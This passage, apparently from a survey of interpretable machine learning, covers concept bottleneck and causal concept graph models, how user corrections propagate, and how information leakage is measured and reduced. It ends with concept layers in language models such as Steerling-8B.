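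A correction changes other concepts only in the direction of the arrows. If the user corrects striped chest first, "adult" remains 0, although a striped chest is good evidence that the bird is an adult. Suppose half the birds are adults, and a striped chest occurs in 90 per cent of adults and 20 per cent of young birds. A bird with a striped chest is then an adult with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. A causal graph doesn't use this evidence because the correction counts as an intervention that sets the chest pattern, although the user has only observed it. The method of Singhi and colleagues can use such evidence because it updates concepts in every direction. The advantage of a graph is that the user can see in advance which values a correction will change.

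### How two graph models work

*Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) puts the concepts and the final answer into one graph. For each of these variables, the network produces two lists of numbers from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and blends them according to the predicted probability. Correcting a value to 1 selects the "present" list.

During training, the model predicts each variable from the true values of the others, much as f learns from true concepts in independent training. A table of weights, A, determines how strongly one variable affects another. Training sets small weights to zero and penalises loops, because a model can't compute two variables in order if each depends on the other. For k variables, the penalty is

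trace((I + (β/k) A∘A)ᵏ) − k.

Here I is a table with ones on its diagonal, β is a scaling constant, A∘A squares every entry of A, and the trace adds up a table's diagonal entries. Raising the table to a power combines arrows into routes between variables, and the diagonal holds the contributions of routes that return to their starting point. With two variables and β = 1, arrows of weight 1 in both directions give a penalty of 0.5, while a single arrow gives 0. After training, the model uses the image to predict the variables that have no incoming arrows, then follows the graph to compute the answer.

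*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule to compute a variable from its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. The rule is a weighted sum of the parents' values, and a separate small network produces new weights for each image. A user can read the weights for one image but can't assume they apply to the next.

Both models were roughly as accurate as ordinary concept bottlenecks before any corrections. On celebrity faces, for instance, Dominici and colleagues report a mean accuracy over all variables of 78.2 per cent for their model, 79.0 for an ordinary bottleneck and 79.6 for a black box.

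### Where the graph comes from

Dominici and colleagues obtained their graphs in two ways. In one version, the model learned the graph along with everything else. In the other, they ran a causal discovery algorithm on the true labels and fixed the resulting graph in the model.

Data alone often can't determine the direction of an arrow. If the adult birds in a table tend to have striped chests, an arrow from "adult" to "striped chest" fits the data just as well as one in the opposite direction. De Felice and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to find the connections, then gave a language model relevant documents and asked it to choose any directions the algorithm had left undecided. The model could also delete a connection. They asked each question ten times and kept the most common answer.

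They tested the method on data generated from five networks whose true connections are known. The table shows the number of mistaken connections in each graph. They treated an ordinary bottleneck as a graph in which every concept points directly to the answer.

| Subject of the network | True connections | Mistakes in an ordinary bottleneck | Mistakes using data only | Mistakes using data and a language model |
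|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung disease | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Proteins in cells | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Car insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Patient monitoring | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hail forecasts | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

The language model helped most with proteins, where using GPT-5 reduced the mistakes to about 3. But it could not replace data, and when it judged every pair of variables in the insurance network by itself, it made 351 mistakes, the largest number possible. Even the combined method left around 20 mistakes in the insurance and hail networks. These tests used 10,000 examples with known labels for every concept.

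### Corrections that spread through the graph

Dominici and colleagues found that, on celebrity faces, seven corrections raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points on the variables the script had not corrected. An ordinary bottleneck gained about as much only after the script had corrected all the concepts. For the final answer alone, three or four corrections in the graph helped about as much as ten or eleven in the other models, partly because the graph shows which concepts can affect the answer.

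The comparison favours the graph models in some ways. The researchers first disturbed the inputs to make the models less accurate, which left more errors to correct. They then corrected the least accurate concepts first in the ordinary models, but started with the concepts that had the most others downstream in the graph models. A correction in an ordinary bottleneck can't improve any other concept, so a measure that includes the other concepts partly reflects the graph models' design. The paper also reports a gain of up to about 25 points on concepts alone, but the vertical axis of the plot it cites ends at 10.

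De Felice and colleagues found a similar pattern on more datasets. As the script corrected concepts from the top of the graph downward, the remaining variables became accurate sooner than in the other models. This order suits a model in which corrections travel downward. When the researchers corrected one concept at a time and measured only the final answer, all the models gained about the same amount. The graph therefore helped mainly by making other intermediate concepts more accurate, which is still useful to anyone who reads them.

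The benefit of a graph to the answer can be clearer when the training data contain a misleading correlation. De Felice and colleagues trained models to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using data in which all the odd digits were green. In the test images, the even digits were green instead. The discovery algorithm drew an arrow from colour to the answer, and the language model removed it. Once the script had corrected the predicted digit, the graph model reached about 90 per cent accuracy. The other models improved less because they still used colour.

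Arrows also let a user block an influence. In an invented hiring task, attractiveness affected whether a person counted as qualified, which in turn affected whether the model recommended hiring them. After the researchers fixed the value of "qualified" in the graph model, attractiveness had no effect on the recommendation. The same change in an ordinary bottleneck with a linear f raised the effect of attractiveness from 12.3 to 21.9 percentage points, because attractiveness was connected directly to the answer. The lack of effect in the graph model follows from how its concepts are connected, as in the no-influence arguments for DisCoCirc.

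### What a wrong graph does

A wrong arrow can turn a right correction into a new error. Suppose the bird model also had a mistaken arrow from "adult" to "plain sides", with the rule

plain sides = 0.1 + 0.7 × adult.

Correcting "adult" to 1 would still raise "striped chest" to 0.9, but would also raise "plain sides" to 0.8. The score would be 2.7 − 1.6 − 1 = 0.1 and the probability only 0.52, compared with 0.82 in the right graph. If the arrow between "adult" and "striped chest" pointed the wrong way, correcting "adult" would change nothing, leaving the probability at 0.35.

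Dominici and colleagues report a real case with pictures of simple shapes, in which a heart on the right is always large and a heart at the top is always red. The discovery algorithm found these rules. The model that learned its own graph made shape depend on size, and colour depend on shape alone. If a user corrected the shape to "heart" in the lower half of a picture, this model would tend to make the colour red, although the dataset has no such rule. This problem could not be detected from the model's accuracy, because it predicted 99.44 per cent of the labels correctly, compared with 99.40 per cent for the model with the right graph.

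The two graphs for celebrity faces also differ. In the first, "attractive" affects "wearing lipstick", but the second reverses the arrow, so correcting "wearing lipstick" would change "attractive" only in the second. Dominici and colleagues say that retraining a model on the same data can produce a different graph. They don't consider this a flaw, because the graph is meant to describe how the model computes its answer, not how the world works. But a correction spreads to the right concepts only if the arrows also match how the things in the picture are related.

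De Felice and colleagues tested the effect of wrong graphs by randomly reversing, adding or removing connections. Accuracy was only 1.6 percentage points lower when they altered every connection than when they altered 5 per cent of them, falling from 71.8 to 70.2 per cent for lung disease and from 74.0 to 72.4 per cent for hail forecasts. They present this as a strength, which it is for prediction, but it is a warning for anyone who relies on the graph to understand or correct the model, since the model can predict about as well with almost any graph.

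It can do so because the network that sets the weights takes the image as input. Suppose a variable has only one parent, with a value of 0.2, and the correct score for the variable is 2. The network can output a weight of 10, whether or not the parent is related to the variable. If a user then corrects the parent to 1, the score jumps to 10 for no good reason. De Felice and colleagues measured only accuracy when they tested wrong graphs, so how often this happens is unknown. Repeating the simulated corrections on those graphs would be a simple way to find out.

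### Making a trained black box correctable

All these models need concepts in their design, but many organisations already have a trained network that lacks them. Koh and colleagues tried to read the bird concepts from an ordinary network with probes, which are simple functions that estimate concepts from a network's internal values. The probes got 9.3 per cent of the concepts wrong, compared with about 3 per cent for the bottlenecks. Koh and colleagues also saw no clear way to change a network's representation of one concept alone.

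Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) proposed a way in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their method looks for the smallest change to the internal values that makes the probe's output match the corrected concept. If z stands for the original values and z′ for the edited ones, it minimises

distance(z, z′) + λ × mismatch(probe(z′), corrected concepts).

The rest of the network then computes its answer from z′. As an illustration, take a layer with two units and a probe that calculates

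striped chest = 0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2.

If the units have values 0.2 and 0.1, the probe outputs 0.2. The smallest change to the units that raises this output to 1 sets them to 0.68 and 0.74.

However, the answer may not change. If the later layers use only 0.8 × unit 1 − 0.6 × unit 2, they receive 0.10 both before and after the edit. The probe has then found a direction that carries information about the chest but doesn't affect the network's decision. Laguna and colleagues therefore trained the network further so that its answers improved after such edits. They measured its "intervenability", the average amount by which supplying the correct concept values reduces prediction error. The extra training made corrections more effective, and on chest x-rays, corrections helped the retrained black boxes more than they helped concept bottlenecks.

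The method needs a relatively small set of examples with concept labels, and those labels can come from a model that matches images with text. It is therefore more practical than building a new bottleneck for every task. But the extra training changes the network, so a successful correction afterwards doesn't show that the original network used the concept. Users also can't verify that the edit changed only the intended concept, because the same internal values may affect other concepts that the probe doesn't measure.

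### Using a correction more than once

In the models so far, a correction applies to only one image, so if the same shadow hides the chest in 50 photographs, the user has to make the same correction 50 times. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) introduces CB2M, which adds a memory to a concept bottleneck. The memory stores the internal representations of images on which the model made mistakes, along with the corrections. When a new image's representation is similar enough to a stored one, CB2M applies the same correction. It can also use similarity to known mistakes to flag new images for a person to check.

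In experiments with misleading correlations and with data that differed from the training set, CB2M applied corrections to new images and identified wrongly predicted concepts. Reusing corrections saves the most work when a model repeats the same kind of mistake. However, a correction can be wrong for a new image if the two images are similar for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, two photographs can have the same shadow even though only one of the birds has a striped chest, and setting striped chest to 1 in both would create an error. A person's mistake would also spread to every similar image, a problem that doesn't appear when a script supplies the true values.

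CBM-HNMU, from *Intervening in Black Box* (2025), goes further and writes changes back into the original network. It trains a concept bottleneck to imitate a black box, removes or replaces concepts that harm the predictions, and then trains the black box to imitate the improved bottleneck. Across several image datasets and types of network, the largest gain in accuracy was about 2.6 percentage points. The method selects harmful concepts automatically by calculating how much each contributes to the predictions, so the experiments test automatic repair more than correction by people. The bottleneck also only approximates the black box, as Rudin would point out, so a concept that looks harmful in the bottleneck may not cause the black box's mistakes.

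## Measurements of information hidden in the concepts

A concept's value can contain information not indicated by its name, like the variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Researchers call this leakage. It can make a model more accurate before any correction and less accurate afterwards.

### A signal between 0.90 and 0.95

Suppose a model has to tell apart two equally common bird species, A and B. Both have striped chests, but their beaks differ in colour. The model's only concept is "striped chest". During joint training, the concept predictor g learns to output 0.90 for species A and 0.95 for species B. Anyone reading these values would take both to mean "present", which is correct. But f, which predicts the answer from the concept, can learn the rule

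score for species B = 100 × striped chest − 92.5.

A bird of species A gets a score of −2.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.08 that it belongs to B. A bird of species B gets a score of 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.92. The model identifies every bird correctly, but it uses the beak colour, which reaches f through a value labelled "striped chest".

If a user confirms the stripes by setting the value to 1, the score is 7.5 for both species and the model assigns every bird to B. Accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent, although the user entered nothing false. Joint training encourages this kind of signal because outputting 0.90 instead of 0.95 barely increases the concept error but greatly reduces the answer error.

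### From early warnings to leakage scores

Two groups described the problem in 2021. As Espinosa Zarlenga recounts in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Mahinpei and colleagues showed that f can use extra information when concept values are continuous, as in the example. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to show that g can predict a concept accurately while also using irrelevant parts of the image. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Margeloiu's group also found that models trained independently came closest to working as intended, while joint and sequential training tended to put extra information into the concepts.

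Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned these warnings into two scores. Both use mutual information, written I, which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Entropy, written H, is the number of bits needed on average to identify a quantity. The concepts-task leakage score measures how much more the predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does:

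concepts-task leakage = max(0, [I(predicted concept, answer) − I(true concept, answer)] / H(answer)).

In the bird example, identifying the species takes one bit. The true concept is "present" for both species, so it contains no information about which species a bird is. The predicted value contains the whole bit, so the score is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum. If a predicted concept contains less information than the true one, the model has learned the concept poorly, and the score is 0.

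The interconcept leakage score does the same for pairs of concepts. It takes the information that two predicted concepts share and subtracts what the true concepts share:

interconcept leakage = max(0, I(predicted i, predicted j) / √(H(predicted i) × H(predicted j)) − I(true i, true j) / √(H(true i) × H(true j))).

Striped chests and red crowns may occur together in real birds, so the score counts only the information that the predicted concepts share beyond what the true concepts share. If the predicted values share 0.5 on this scale and the true values share 0.3, the score is 0.2. For a whole model, Parisini and colleagues average each score over the concepts or pairs of concepts.

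Ordinary accuracy can miss large differences in leakage. In one comparison, two models for pictures of simple 3D shapes both predicted essentially every concept and answer correctly. When a script replaced all the concepts with their true values, one model stayed as accurate as a predictor trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points below that level. Both leakage scores were higher for the second model.

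To test the scores more broadly, the researchers trained many models with different amounts of concept supervision and measured how far each fell short after a full correction. Across eight datasets, the correlation between this shortfall and concepts-task leakage ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For interconcept leakage it ranged from 0.41 to 0.86, and for an older measure from −0.06 to 0.82. The scores are useful but far from perfect predictors. Concepts-task leakage accounts for about half of the variation in the shortfall on bird photographs, where the correlation was 0.72, and about a quarter on skin lesions, where it was 0.49. Some of the models had very weak concept supervision, which makes a strong correlation easier to find than it would be among models a developer might consider using.

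### Causes of leakage and advice for designers

Parisini and colleagues identify four main causes:

- **Weak supervision.** Giving the concepts more weight in training reduces leakage but doesn't remove it, and too much can make the model fail at the task or leak more again.
- **Values with too much room.** A yes-or-no concept needs one bit, but a probability can hold more, as in the bird example. Raw scores without limits leaked more than probabilities.
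- **Missing concepts.** A model may recommend cancer treatment from features of a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, when the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. It may then hide information about the spread in the value for tumour grade. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- **A predictor f that is too simple.** If the answer depends on combinations of concepts and f can only add them up, g may encode the combinations in the concepts. This increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

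Because of the last cause, choosing a simple f so that people can read it can make the concepts less trustworthy.

The researchers advise developers to start by training several versions of f, of varying complexity, on the true concepts. If even a complex f does badly, the concepts are incomplete, and the developer should add some or accept that the task doesn't suit this approach. If only the simple versions do badly, f is the problem. The researchers then advise choosing concept values that hold no more information than the labels require, and using the leakage scores to decide how much weight to give the concepts in training.

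A model can respond well to corrections and still have leakage. Concept embedding models have a "present" and an "absent" list of numbers for each concept, as does the graph model by Dominici and colleagues, and a correction selects one of the two. Simulated corrections during training always select the list that matches the truth, so the network can learn to put more information about the answer in that list. Parisini and colleagues found this effect on two of five datasets, including the bird photographs. A correction then improves the answer partly because it selects the list with the extra information, which is a reason for caution about simulated corrections in models trained on them.

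### Whether some leakage is acceptable

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers shouldn't try to eliminate leakage, because real concept lists are usually incomplete. On bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts, a model trained to avoid leakage identified 47.6 per cent of species correctly. A model with 500 additional unnamed values reached 73.3 per cent and predicted the named concepts almost equally well. It also responded well to corrections, because training penalised wrong answers it gave after a script had set every concept to its true value.

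Judging by its largest weights, the leaky model also seemed to use the concepts normally. For each species, about 4.3 of the five largest weights were the same as in the leak-free model, compared with about 4.5 between two leak-free models trained from different random starting points. Without the added penalty, the overlap was only 2.0. The largest weights don't show the combined contribution of the 500 unnamed values, which must be large because the model was about 26 percentage points more accurate with them. A user who reads the named concepts therefore sees only part of the reason for an answer.

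Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the unnamed values supply the information that the concepts lack and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a correction changes. By contrast, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that leaked information about the answer can be useful if it is well controlled, but treats leakage between concepts as always undesirable.

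In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that corrections can do any amount of harm even if the second of the two conditions holds exactly and the first almost exactly. This is because f learns from combinations of predicted concepts and unnamed values, and a correction changes only the concepts. Suppose one unnamed value signals that g has probably got "striped chest" wrong, and f has learned to reverse the concept whenever this signal is present. If a user corrects the concept, the signal remains, and f reverses the corrected value.

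The harm may appear only when a user corrects some but not all of the concepts, as a busy person would. Verghese and colleagues trained models with unnamed values on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 improved the predictions on average, but in 91.2 per cent of the orders the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for each correction that increases the error reduced this to 51.4 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent. These percentages overstate the problem, because the error usually rose very little. The largest increase averaged 0.0054 without the extra penalty and 0.0004 with it, in units of the model's training error.

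### Giving a model its own answers

A simple test for leakage is to round each concept value to 0 or 1 and give the rounded values back to the model. In the example with two bird species, 0.90 and 0.95 would both become 1. A human reader would interpret the rounded values the same way as the originals, so if accuracy falls, the model was using information that the rounding removed.

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a synthetic benchmark in which the true rule is known and every concept can be controlled. The task is to classify pictures of invented robots as "Glorps" or "Drents" from body parts such as feet and knees. The training pictures include only six of the ten foot shapes in the test pictures. An ordinary network classified 88 per cent of the robots correctly. The table gives the accuracy of basic concept bottlenecks with different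 concept lists, before and after correcting every concept the model was unsure about.

| Source of the concepts | No corrections | Perfect corrections | Simulated expert, right 80% of the time | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| What people could list from the training robots | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
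| Chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 49.9% |

For the three automated lists, even perfect corrections made the models worse. With concepts labelled by CLIP, a network that matches images with text, accuracy fell almost to that of a coin toss. Rounding the models' own concept predictions lowered accuracy by a similar amount. This is strong evidence of leakage, because rounding doesn't change which concepts a model predicts are present. The same drop occurred on two real datasets. It matters in practice because automated lists are a popular way to avoid the cost of labelling.

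A different problem arose because the list of concepts that people could make from the training robots had none for the unseen foot shapes. After perfect corrections, the model correctly classified 77 per cent of the robots with unseen feet and 92 per cent of the others. Three more flexible designs pass extra image information to f, which could in principle have made up for the missing concept, but none of them beat the ordinary network after perfect corrections with this list.

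The benchmark also shows why a corrector's average accuracy is a poor guide to how useful its corrections will be. The simulated expert and the language model each got about 80 per cent of the concepts right on the first two lists. But the expert's corrections produced 42 per cent of the gain that perfect corrections would have, and the language model's produced only 11 per cent. Most of the language model's errors were about whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

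In a second task, models checked whether Sudoku boards were valid from 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. They could pass boards to a person but had to be right on 99 per cent of those they handled themselves. With clear images, the basic concept bottleneck handled about 80 per cent of boards, and an ordinary network about 3 per cent. With blurred images, the bottleneck's share fell to 59 per cent, although its accuracy on each concept fell by only a few percentage points. Small errors add up over 27 concepts. If errors are independent, an error rate of 1 per cent per concept leads to at least one mistake on 24 per cent of boards, and a rate of 3 per cent leads to at least one on 56 per cent.

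### Deliberately wrong concepts

If a model uses its named concepts, its predictions should improve when it is given correct concept values and worsen when it is given wrong ones. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2026) tests both effects on photographs of birds, animals and faces. It compares an ordinary concept bottleneck, a concept embedding model, and a bottleneck with a penalty that encourages the internal units supporting each concept to form a coherent group.

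On the bird dataset, supplying correct concept values helped the model with the penalty almost as much as it helped the ordinary bottleneck, and helped the embedding model less. When every concept value was wrong, the model with the penalty lost more accuracy than the embedding model. The other datasets gave similar results. The researchers conclude that less information was bypassing the concepts in the model with the penalty. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

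A strong reaction to wrong values doesn't rule out leakage either. In the example with two bird species, changing "striped chest" from 0.95 to 0 lowers the score from 2.5 to −92.5 and changes the answer from B to A, even though the model uses that value to transmit beak colour. Huang and colleagues recognise this and describe their result as responsiveness, not as a direct measurement of leakage. Rounding the values can reveal such leakage, while wrong values can help find models that ignore their concepts.

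Another test shuffles the concept labels in the training data so that they no longer describe the images. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that models with yes-or-no concepts stayed at or near that level. A model that gets continuous concept values without human labels was almost as accurate as with the true labels, so its accuracy depended very little on what the concepts were called.

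### A polyp classifier that barely needs any single concept

In *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a concept bottleneck for 508 colonoscopy images. It sorts growths into conventional polyps, malignant polyps and sessile serrated lesions, which are flat and easy to miss. The 62 concepts include "mucus cap" and "spontaneous bleeding". A model that matches medical images with text, rather than a doctor, scored how well each concept fitted each image.

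Ji and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most members of each group and raises few false alarms. The bottleneck scored 95.2 per cent and an ordinary network 95.0. When they set each concept to zero in turn in a version that scored 93.8 per cent, the score changed by between −0.80 and +0.40 percentage points. They conclude that the model's reasoning is spread over many concepts, as when doctors combine several signs.

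That explanation is possible, because with 62 concepts and only three groups, other concepts can easily make up for a missing one. But the result would look the same if the names mattered little and information about the group were spread over all 62 values. The researchers' comparison supports this second explanation. When they trained the bottleneck without concept scores, so that nothing connected the 62 values to their names, it still reached 92.9 per cent. The names therefore added about 0.9 points to the version used in the switch-off test, roughly as much as the most important single concept did.

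The images may also have contained a clue unrelated to medicine. All the images of serrated lesions were 1,280 by 720 pixels, and all the others were 1,920 by 1,080. The researchers resized them to the same dimensions, but differences in sharpness could have remained, and any of the 62 values could have encoded them. The researchers also had no patient identifiers, so some images of the same patient may have been in both the training and the test data.

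The study shows that a layer of 62 values needn't reduce accuracy, but it gives little reason to think that the model uses those values to represent the concepts they're named after. Rounding the values or training on shuffled concept scores would test this better than switching the values off one at a time. Doctors could also label the concepts in a sample of images, and the researchers could check whether those labels improve the model's answers.

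### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to convert every concept to yes or no before f receives it. In the example with two species, both values become 1, so they no longer carry information about beak colour. Parisini and colleagues found practically no leakage in models of this kind when g and f were trained separately. However, the conversion can reduce accuracy. In the comparison by Galliamov and colleagues, jointly trained models identified 65.0 per cent of birds correctly with yes-or-no concepts and 70.8 per cent with continuous ones, while a black box reached 91.9 per cent. Rounding also discards legitimate information about g's uncertainty, because f receives the same value whether g gave a concept a probability of 51 or 99 per cent.

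Galliamov and colleagues keep continuous values but penalise the amount of information they contain about the image. Training aims to maximise

I(internal features, concepts) + I(concepts, answer) − β × I(image, concepts),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers report that this reduces leakage and makes corrections more effective. On birds, it raised accuracy for all the models they tried, for example from 70.8 to 72.7 per cent for the continuous one. On animals the results were mixed, and one version of the penalty lowered the accuracy of a model with yes-or-no concepts from 83.6 to 82.3 per cent. The paper's claim of consistent improvement is therefore too strong.

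In this formula, one hidden bit about the answer increases both I(concepts, answer) and I(image, concepts) by one bit, so if β is less than 1, the reward for hiding it exceeds the penalty. The penalty should therefore work well against irrelevant details, such as the background, but less well against beak colour hidden in the concept "striped chest", because beak colour helps to identify the species.

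A third approach lets people see what the model counts as an example of a concept. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot et al., 2026) describes a system in which software first cuts an image into parts. The model then matches each part to one of a limited set of example images, called prototypes, each of which has a list of yes-or-no concepts. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", then "red" means that a part matches one of those two images. A user can check whether each prototype shows the concepts on its list.

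The user can also change the table. Relabelling a prototype corrects every image that the model matches to it, and deleting one removes a misleading example. A user's mistake also affects every image matched to that prototype. Colamonaco and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of other leading concept models, but their method needs concept labels for training and a way to cut images into meaningful parts. A neural network still decides which prototype a part resembles, so a user can see, for example, that the model matched a shadow to a picture of stripes but can't see why it did.

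## Editing the intermediate steps of language models

A bird classifier can work with about a hundred concepts, but nobody can list every concept a general-purpose language model might need. Developers have still given such models two kinds of intermediate steps that people can edit: a layer of named concepts inside the network, like the ten values in the knee model, and the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

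### Concepts for sorting text

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) began with the easier task of classification, such as deciding whether a restaurant review is positive or negative. They used ChatGPT to list concepts for each class, which gave 208 to 476 concepts per dataset. They then used software to score how similar each text was to each concept, and trained a language model to reproduce the scores. A layer of weighted sums predicted the class from these concept scores alone.

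With these raw scores, the concept models were about 1 to 5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary fine-tuned model. The researchers then set a concept's score to zero whenever it came from the list for a different class. This narrowed the gap to about half a point at most, and the concept model was slightly more accurate on two of the four datasets.

However, the second step uses the correct answer to write the concept labels. Suppose a positive review says the lobster was overpriced. "Overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, so this step sets its training label to zero even though the review mentions it. The concept's value then means something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review", which is a form of leakage. The gain in accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concepts describe the text better.

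Sun and colleagues also switched off "overpriced" altogether, reasoning that people disagree about what counts as expensive. This changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. Another language model classified 79 per cent of those reviews as complaining about the price, so the edit mostly affected the intended reviews. But it probably didn't make the predictions more accurate. A model that is right on 98 per cent of the 38,000 test reviews makes only about 740 mistakes, so most of the 2,726 predictions must have matched the reviewers' ratings before the edit.

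### Concepts for writing text

A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands of options, and a few hundred concepts can't carry enough information for that choice. Sun and colleagues therefore added a layer of unnamed values beside the named concepts in Llama 3 8B, an open language model. The named concepts were the classes of each dataset, which for news articles were world, sport, business and technology.

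If the unnamed layer also encodes that an article is about sport, the model can write about sport regardless of the value of the "sport" concept in the named layer. To prevent this, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed layer, while training that layer to prevent the classifier from doing so. They then set one concept to a high value and the others to zero, had the model generate text without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check the text's topic.

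| Dataset | On topic without the extra training | On topic with it |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp reviews | 69% | 95% |
| News | 52% | 85% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 21% | 76% |

Most of the improvement in user control came from the extra training that kept the named concepts' content out of the unnamed layer. Having named concepts in the network was not enough to give a user control.

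The concept model's text was also somewhat less fluent, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when another language model can predict the text more easily. On Yelp reviews, perplexity was 13.0 for the concept model and 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned one. On news, it was 18.3 and 12.5. Sun and colleagues consider such differences too small to affect quality, since perplexity can rise to around 500 when text stops being fluent. But the concept model's perplexity on Yelp was nearly double, which is hard to describe as similar performance.

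### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

Guide Labs built concepts into a language model from the start of training. Its model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and writes by filling in masked tokens in blocks of 64. Madsen and colleagues first used software to extract free-form tags from millions of documents and merge them into 33,732 concepts. Most of these concepts are topics, and 38 per cent belong to science. A trained annotator model then labelled about 11 billion passages with the concepts.

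The labels show that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which word. During training, the model gives each token its own probability for each concept, and Madsen and colleagues combine them with the formula

P(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

With three tokens at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. One confident token is enough to match the label, so the model has to learn where the concept belongs without being given its position.

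The concept layer comes after all the transformer's other layers, just before the model scores the possible tokens. It splits the transformer's internal state into three parts:

state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual.

There are 101,196 unnamed concepts, three times as many as named ones, and the model learns them without labels. The residual is what the named and unnamed concepts leave out. Because the last step is linear, each token's score is also an exact sum of contributions from individual concepts and the residual. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute at each position, so a reader has at most 160 concepts to consider rather than more than 100,000.

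### How much bypasses the names

Steerling-8B is not a strict bottleneck. It splits the state that the transformer produced into three parts, one of which is a residual defined as whatever the other two leave out. The parts therefore always add up to the original state, and the last step receives the same information as it would without a concept layer. An edit to a concept works only if the residual stays fixed, because a residual recomputed after the edit would cancel it.

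An earlier design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), came closer to a strict bottleneck. It used only named and unnamed concepts, and Ismail and colleagues wrote that every prediction had to pass through them. Guide Labs later tested designs with and without a residual at a smaller scale. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a text, accuracy levelled off at about 31 per cent without the residual and reached 36 per cent with it. That difference is large given that guessing gives 25 per cent, and Madsen and colleagues kept the residual.

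They did discourage the model from relying on the residual by randomly dropping it during training. According to Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), removing the residual from the trained model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This doesn't contradict the smaller test, because a model can learn to use a residual during training and later work without it on some tasks.

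Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 89.3 per cent of the output of the version trained to follow instructions. This figure needs careful reading for two reasons. It counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it puts no lower limit on the share of the named ones. It also ignores signs:

concept share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|).

Suppose the named concepts add 6 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 5, and the residual adds 1. The concept share, measured by absolute contributions, is 11/12, or 92 per cent, but removing the residual would halve the final score from 2 to 1.

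The named and unnamed parts can also overlap. If an unnamed concept carries information about sport, a user who removes "sport" may remove only some of the topic's influence. Sun and colleagues' extra training was meant to solve this problem. Guide Labs penalises overlap during training, and its measure of overlap fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the middle stage. It then rose to 2.86 when the company trained the model to follow instructions.

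### Whether the names are right

Language models wrote the concept names, so Madsen and colleagues had people check some of them. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. They found a recognisable concept in 55 per cent, a borderline one in 27 per cent and mostly noise in 17 per cent. In a second round, on 34 concepts, annotators rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, while names written by other people averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less.

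This is good evidence that the naming method can match people, but it covers about one concept in a thousand. It also tests the names against the labelled text, not against what the trained model uses each concept for. To test the names against the model's use, the researchers listed the tokens that a concept makes more likely and had a language model rate how well they fitted the name. The average rating was 3.81 out of 5, but neither test would reveal leakage.

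The way concepts are used in training affects these scores, as it did for concept bottlenecks on images. In a small test, Guide Labs at first always replaced the model's own concept values with the labelled ones, then reduced this to half of the time. The fit between names and tokens rose to about 3.7. When it phased out the labelled values, the fit stalled near 2.6. The model predicted text equally well either way, so Madsen and colleagues could detect the difference only by measuring the concepts separately.

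### The cost in ability

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and on six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
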